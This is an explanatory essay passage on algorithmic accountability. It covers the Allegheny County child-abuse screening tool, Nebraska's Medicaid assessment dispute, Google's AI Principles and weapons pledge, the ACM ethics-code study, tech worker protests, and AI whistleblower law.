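Virginia Eubanks presented a harder case at the symposium, because the agency involved had been unusually open. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a screening tool for its child abuse hotline in 2016. The tool searches county records about a family and produces a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. A call screener considers the score along with the caller's allegation and decides whether to send an investigator. Academics led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein built the tool, though Whittaker and colleagues attributed it to a private vendor.

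The developers told Eubanks that the system could reveal whether screeners treated families of different races differently. Eubanks replied that the bias came in earlier, when neighbors, teachers and doctors decided whom to report. Suppose callers report 20 of every 1,000 white families and 70 of every 1,000 Black families, and screeners investigate half the calls about each group. Investigators would then visit 10 of every 1,000 white families and 35 of every 1,000 Black families, a rate 3.5 times as high, but an audit of the screeners would find no racial difference in how they handled calls. Eubanks said this allowed a "vast structural bias to sneak in the back door".

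According to Quartz, Virginia Eubanks said that communities report Black and biracial families "350% more" than white families, which would literally mean 4.5 times as often. Her book, *Automating Inequality*, says three and a half times. The figure measures calls to the hotline, not investigations or actual abuse, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from callers' prejudice and how much from poverty or real danger to children. Her argument requires only that some of the gap is unjustified. Whittaker and colleagues also complained that the tool draws disproportionately on data about poor families and so subjects them to more investigation.

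The county began its defense by comparing the tool with screeners working without it, who have little time and cannot read hundreds of records about a family. The developers found that before the tool, screeners had dismissed 27 percent of the calls it would have rated as highest risk and investigated 48 percent of those it would have rated lowest. Because these figures depend on the tool's scores being right, they show disagreement more than error. But a child's death after a dismissed call is also an injustice, and the victim is often poor.

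Later evaluations gave the county some support. In 2019 Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University compared outcomes before and after the county introduced the tool. With the tool in use, investigators more often found that the children they visited needed help, and the gap between Black and white children in the rate of opened cases narrowed. The tool did not make screeners more consistent with one another. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the tool's effect from other changes in the county.

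A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores, and in 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions and found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percent between the rates at which the county investigated calls about Black and white children. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 percent. Both findings support the county's choice to leave the decision with people, which Arkansas had not done. The second is also evidence against the idea that the algorithm was less biased than the screeners.

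The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial of a similar tool in Colorado. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave some child protection workers access to the tool's scores and withheld them from others. Children suffered fewer injuries when the workers could see the scores. Such a trial can show that a tool helps screeners, but it covers only calls that have already been made, so it does not address Eubanks's objection about who gets reported.

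### The case for reviews before adoption

Because lawsuits usually begin after someone has been harmed, Rashida Richardson, who directed AI Now's policy research, and her co-authors on the AI Now report wanted agencies to carry out algorithmic impact assessments before adopting such systems. Under the institute's plan, the people affected would help define a system's purpose, evaluate it before and after its introduction, and be able to reject it.

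Their example was Boston, where the school district used an algorithm to change school start times. The plan was meant to let teenagers sleep later, save money on buses and treat students of color more fairly. But children in some families would have started school at very different hours, which is hardest on parents whose jobs have fixed shifts. After a public outcry, the city dropped the plan and the superintendent resigned. If the district had asked those parents first, it might have learned of the problem in time to change the design.

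The Arkansas case supports the proposal only in part. State officials published a 242-page packet in 2015 and invited comments, but few readers could have guessed from it that hours of care would change. An assessment that required a plain description and a trial run on existing recipients could have exposed the large cuts, and perhaps the coding mistake. But the public did understand the rule in 2018, and the legislature still let it pass. An assessment is also weaker than a lawsuit if the agency can ignore the result.

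New York City created a task force on automated decision systems in 2018 to recommend rules for all its agencies, but officials did not give its members a full list of the systems in use. The task force's November 2019 report made general recommendations but did not assess any particular system. A critical "shadow report" edited by Richardson followed the next month. Canada went further and required impact assessments for automated decisions by federal departments, with stricter safeguards for riskier systems.

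In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and offer people a way to appeal, though agencies may waive these requirements. The rules do not cover state agencies, which run Medicaid home care. The Federation of American Scientists noted that state agencies must obey Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in Medicaid based on race, disability and other traits. But that law does not require testing an algorithm before its first use.

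### Nebraska's version of the same dispute

Whether a lawsuit can do more than remove one system depends partly on what other states learn from it. Nebraska's experience is discouraging. The state began using interRAI assessments, from the same family of tools as Arkansas's, for elderly and disabled people in 2021, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026). In July 2025 it extended them to people with developmental disabilities. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 900 people in this group then lost some of the funding for their daily care, and that Ohio and Indiana were also introducing the tool.

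In a July 2026 presentation, the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services (2026) defended the tool as standardized, rigorously tested and federally approved. This is a fair answer to the charge that the questions are arbitrary, but it does not show that Nebraska's assessors score people correctly or that the funding attached to each result is enough. Arkansas's tool also had a research record, and its problems came from the installation, the scoring and the hours the state chose.

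Individual appeals again changed little. By the end of January 2026 the department had closed 107 of them and lost none. It upheld its decision in 61, and the other 46 were dismissed or withdrawn, some after staff adjusted the assessment. Even a successful appeal would have helped only the person who appealed, because the algorithm stays the same for everyone else, as Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out.

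Political pressure brought changes faster in Nebraska than in Arkansas. In April 2026 the legislature passed a bill that set training requirements for assessors and required supervisors to review reductions immediately. In August the department hired a consulting firm to review the tool (Dunker 2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*). Mental health professionals were still pointing to errors in September (Bamer 2026, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*).

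De Liban is involved in this dispute too, through TechTonic Justice, which he now leads. In May 2026 the group joined three others in a lawsuit on behalf of Nicholas Bessey, a Nebraskan with developmental disabilities. Legal Aid of Nebraska announced the suit in *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026). TechTonic Justice's report *Inescapable AI* extends De Liban's argument to the software that landlords, employers and schools use on people with low incomes.

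Lost benefits have become harder to recover through federal courts in both states. In August 2025 the Eighth Circuit, whose rulings bind those courts, dismissed a Nebraskan's suit over a notice ending her Medicaid coverage. According to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*, the judges found no continuing violation, and states are generally immune from federal suits over past violations. The Arkansas plaintiffs had avoided this problem in 2022 because the state reassessed them every year and could repeat the harm. Lawyers can still challenge a continuing practice, which helps suits against an algorithm more than claims for care that one person has already lost.

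According to the National Health Law Program, one of the groups behind Bessey's lawsuit, he wants the court to make Nebraska adopt an objective assessment that meets state law and due process, and to bar the state from using the current one until it does.

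## Ethics codes, human rights law and tech worker organizing

A state owes due process to the people whose benefits it cuts, so Legal Aid of Arkansas could sue in federal court. A company that builds software for military drones usually has no similar duty to explain itself to the public. Google published ethics principles and promised to follow them. At the symposium, Philip Alston argued for human rights law instead, and the closing panel favored organizing by workers allied with researchers.

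### Google's AI Principles

*Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (Coldewey, 2018) reported that Sundar Pichai called the principles he published on 7 June 2018 "concrete standards" that would govern Google's research, products and business decisions. The most concrete part was the list of things Google would not build. City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles* reported that the list included technologies likely to cause overall harm and weapons meant to injure people. It also included technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of human rights.

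Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, told customers that Google's cloud division would give up certain government contracts but keep supporting the military in other ways. In October, eight days before the symposium, Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Even so, MIT Technology Review cited Google's bid as a sign that the principles had failed.

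Lucy Suchman, who spoke on the closing panel, objected that such principles are "vacuous" without "the requisite bodies for deliberation, appeal, and redress", as Whittaker and colleagues quoted her. Google's ban on weapons, for example, covered technologies that "directly facilitate injury to people", but someone has to decide whether software that picks out objects in drone footage does so. A body for deliberation would let people other than executives argue the point before Google signed a contract. Appeal would let them challenge the decision, and redress would provide a remedy to people the software had harmed. An article in The Conversation noted that the principles did not say how people could bring a claim. Google's withdrawal from JEDI doesn't resolve Suchman's objection, since the same executives were free to decide differently next time.

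Whittaker and colleagues recommended outside auditors, a board seat for employees and external ethics advisory boards. Google appointed an outside AI ethics council in 2019 but disbanded it within weeks, after employees campaigned against one of its members. Even if it had survived, an advisory council that management could dissolve so easily would not have met Suchman's objection.

### The ethics-code experiment

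Principles might still work by changing how engineers think. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this at North Carolina State University in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The founders cited this study in their opening talk.

The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of 78 that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 90, the control group, only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

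Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most of them adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. In one, the participant could copy the company's source code to a personal drive to work on at home, or stay late at the office. For each scenario, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, for students or professionals.

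The experiment cannot support MIT Technology Review's report that reading a code "does nothing" to change engineers' behavior. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and warned that a larger sample might reveal an effect. In the scenario about collecting user data, 28 percent of students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44 percent of those who did not. The study was too small to distinguish that gap from chance. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the study compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics. Several earlier studies in other fields had found that codes reduced unethical choices.

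In the same experiment, nineteen students recognized that one scenario resembled Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests, and none of them said they would write such a program. Other students were more willing. Engineers may learn more from news of a real scandal than from a code of ethics, though students who follow the news may differ in other ways from those who don't.

### Alston's human rights argument

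Alston objected that ethics has no agreed content. MIT Technology Review illustrated the problem with the Moral Machine, a project in which researchers asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The answers varied widely between cultures. Alston told the symposium that human rights are in the Constitution and the Bill of Rights, and that "they've been interpreted by courts". He said "there's no hard anchor" until human rights enter the discussion of AI.

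This would supply much of what Suchman found missing. A company can interpret "be socially beneficial" however it likes, but judges decide what due process means. The person harmed can also bring a legal claim. In Arkansas, one such right had forced the state to explain its cuts in plain language.

But the Constitution and human rights treaties mainly bind governments. They apply to a company most easily when it sells to a government agency or when a legislature turns a right into a law for businesses. They also offer weak protection in Alston's own field, poverty. The United States has never ratified the main treaty on economic and social rights, and the Arkansas plaintiffs had a constitutional right to proper notice but not to a particular number of hours of care.

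Days before the symposium, the Data & Society Research Institute published a report recommending that companies assess the human rights impact of their AI systems from design through use. Unless a law requires these assessments, companies can skip them, just as they can ignore their own ethics principles.

### From Project Maven to the walkout

Computer scientists had organized against military uses of their work since the early 1980s. In 2016, thousands of tech workers pledged not to build databases for targeting religious minorities or for mass deportations. The protests of 2018 were larger, and the first achieved its goal.

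Project Maven used Google's image recognition to flag objects in drone footage for human analysts. Amr Gaber, a Google software engineer, heard about it from colleagues on the company's internal forums and helped write a letter asking Pichai to cancel it. That April, Fortune (2018) reported that some employees also feared Maven would lead to the JEDI contract. More than 4,000 employees signed the letter, but *Transcript of UN remarks by Amr Gaber at CCW* (Gaber, 2018) records him telling a United Nations meeting on weapons that this "alone was not enough". He credited the result to a combination of workers, academics, students and outside groups. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) published a supporting letter from researchers, which lists Suchman first among its 1,179 signatories.

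On 1 June a Google executive reportedly told staff that the company would not extend its work on Maven, according to the Arms Control Association. Six days later Google published its AI Principles, its best evidence that it could regulate itself. Gaber said the employees' protest had sped up their publication.

That month the Trump administration was separating immigrant children from their parents, and the protests spread. Microsoft employees asked their company to end its contract with ICE, and Salesforce employees objected to their company's contract with the border protection agency. Amazon employees asked their company to stop selling Rekognition to police and to stop hosting Palantir, which supplied software to ICE. Gaber credited employees of the consulting firm McKinsey with getting the firm to cancel its ICE contract, but mentioned no such success at Amazon, Microsoft or Salesforce.

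In August journalists revealed Project Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China. According to Gaber, Google had hidden the project's true nature even from some of the people working on it. Whittaker and colleagues later recommended giving workers the right to know what they are building. More than 700 Google employees publicly joined Amnesty International's call to cancel Dragonfly. Pichai defended it as "exploratory", and Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

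The biggest protest came on 1 November 2018, two weeks after the symposium, when about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of Google offices around the world. The immediate cause was a New York Times report that Andy Rubin, the former head of Android, had received a $90 million exit package after accusations of sexual misconduct. Although AI didn't prompt the walkout, Vicki Tardif, who helped lead it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, said the organizers drew on networks that had formed over Maven and Dragonfly, according to Unicorn Riot's *Tech Workers Rise Up*.

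A week later Google stopped forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to private arbitration instead of court. Facebook, Square, eBay and Airbnb did the same. But Google's management kept its control over what the company built. Google ignored the demand for an employee on its board and gave nothing to the contractors who made up more than half its workforce, according to Tech Workers Coalition's *Google Walkout Ripples Across the Industry* (2018).

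In April 2019 Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, two of the walkout's organizers, accused Google of retaliating against them (Kowitt, 2019). Whittaker wrote that Google had told her to give up her work on AI ethics and her post at AI Now to keep her job, according to the AI Now Institute. Google denied retaliating against either woman. The two said that more than 300 people had submitted their own accounts of retaliation, according to the ACLU of Florida, and employees held a sit-in on 1 May. The accounts suggest that many employees thought organizing had hurt their careers, though they do not prove Google's motive in any one case.

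Whittaker left that July. By then four of the seven walkout organizers had resigned, Wired reported. In a farewell note, *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, Whittaker wrote that centralized power "rarely concedes without collective action". Whittaker also urged colleagues to unionize and to protect conscientious objectors and whistleblowers, according to Boing Boing.

### Whether employees speak for the public

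The Patriot Post's *Shame on Google for Treating the U.S. Military as Evil* (2018) attacked the company for giving in to its workforce over Project Maven. The democratic argument for this view is that voters choose the government that sets defense policy, while nobody elected Google's engineers. The 4,000 employees who signed the protest letter were only about one in twenty of the company's workforce, and they would not have to answer for it if the military made worse decisions without Google's software.

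Gaber replied that nobody elected the executives either. He told the UN meeting that technology companies make decisions that affect billions of people but answer to shareholders, not to democratic processes. He asked for public oversight and transparency, and for employees to have a share in decisions.

This reply works better against Google's executives than against the Pentagon, which, unlike them, is accountable to elected officials. But engineers who refuse to build something do not stop the government from getting it elsewhere. They can also tell voters about projects that companies and agencies would rather keep quiet. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that whistleblowers had largely driven the year's activism by disclosing secret projects to journalists. Such disclosures can be useful to the public even if the whistleblower represents no one else.

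### What became of the weapons pledge

Google dropped its promise not to build weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, when it removed the list of forbidden applications from its principles. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security. Donig's *A Vanishing Act* places the original promises in a period, from 2016 to 2022, when technology companies responded to public anger with statements of responsibility. There are serious arguments for letting an elected government buy the best software available. But Google's critics had no body they could appeal to against the change, as Suchman had warned.

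Protest had also become riskier. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. Google fired about 50 people, by the organizers' count, and said they had disrupted other employees' work. American labor law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but whether it protects protests over a customer or a product is much less clear.

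The closest repeat of the Maven dispute came in April 2026, when more than 600 employees petitioned Pichai to stay out of a partnership with the Pentagon. Google signed a contract allowing the use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes appealing to senior managers to stop the deal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, insisted afterward that the company's AI principles "haven't changed".

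The petition had far fewer signatures than the Maven letter, but it may have failed mainly because the Pentagon had other suppliers. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). With seven others available, a refusal by Google would have had little effect on the military. Engineers may also have lost some of the bargaining power that Whittaker and colleagues relied on in 2018. In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* describes the technology workforce as increasingly precarious.

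Some of the opponents then left. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a Google director had resigned over the military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Resigning in protest can draw attention to a contract, but it also leaves one fewer critic inside the company.

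Liguori helped win a concession. She had criticized Google publicly despite agreeing never to disparage it. According to Breese, an executive told Google's UK staff in early November that the company would not enforce this clause against people who criticized it after leaving. If Google keeps its word, former employees can now speak more freely.

Insiders elsewhere may have had more influence. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over the dangers of AI went viral in September 2026. The company's chief executive then called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It is not clear that the resignation caused either step. Both were voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month.

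### What whistleblower law covers

American law gives little protection to employees who object to something legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that private-sector protections usually depend on reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that many of the dangers that worry AI researchers break no law. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Press coverage made the company back down.

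California has since passed SB 53, an AI safety law that protects some disclosures. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the disclosure must concern a catastrophic danger, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold for protection. It would cover warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment also covers contractors, who had gained nothing from the 2018 walkout. The National Whistleblower Center was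 still campaigning for the act in October.

Even this law would meet only part of the AI Now report's recommendation to protect dissenting employees. It would help an employee who warns the government about a dangerous model, but not employees who ask their employer to turn down a lawful contract, as the signers of the Maven letter did, or anyone who refuses to do such work. Whittaker and colleagues asked companies to protect these employees too, but that protection would depend on the same voluntary promises as an ethics code.
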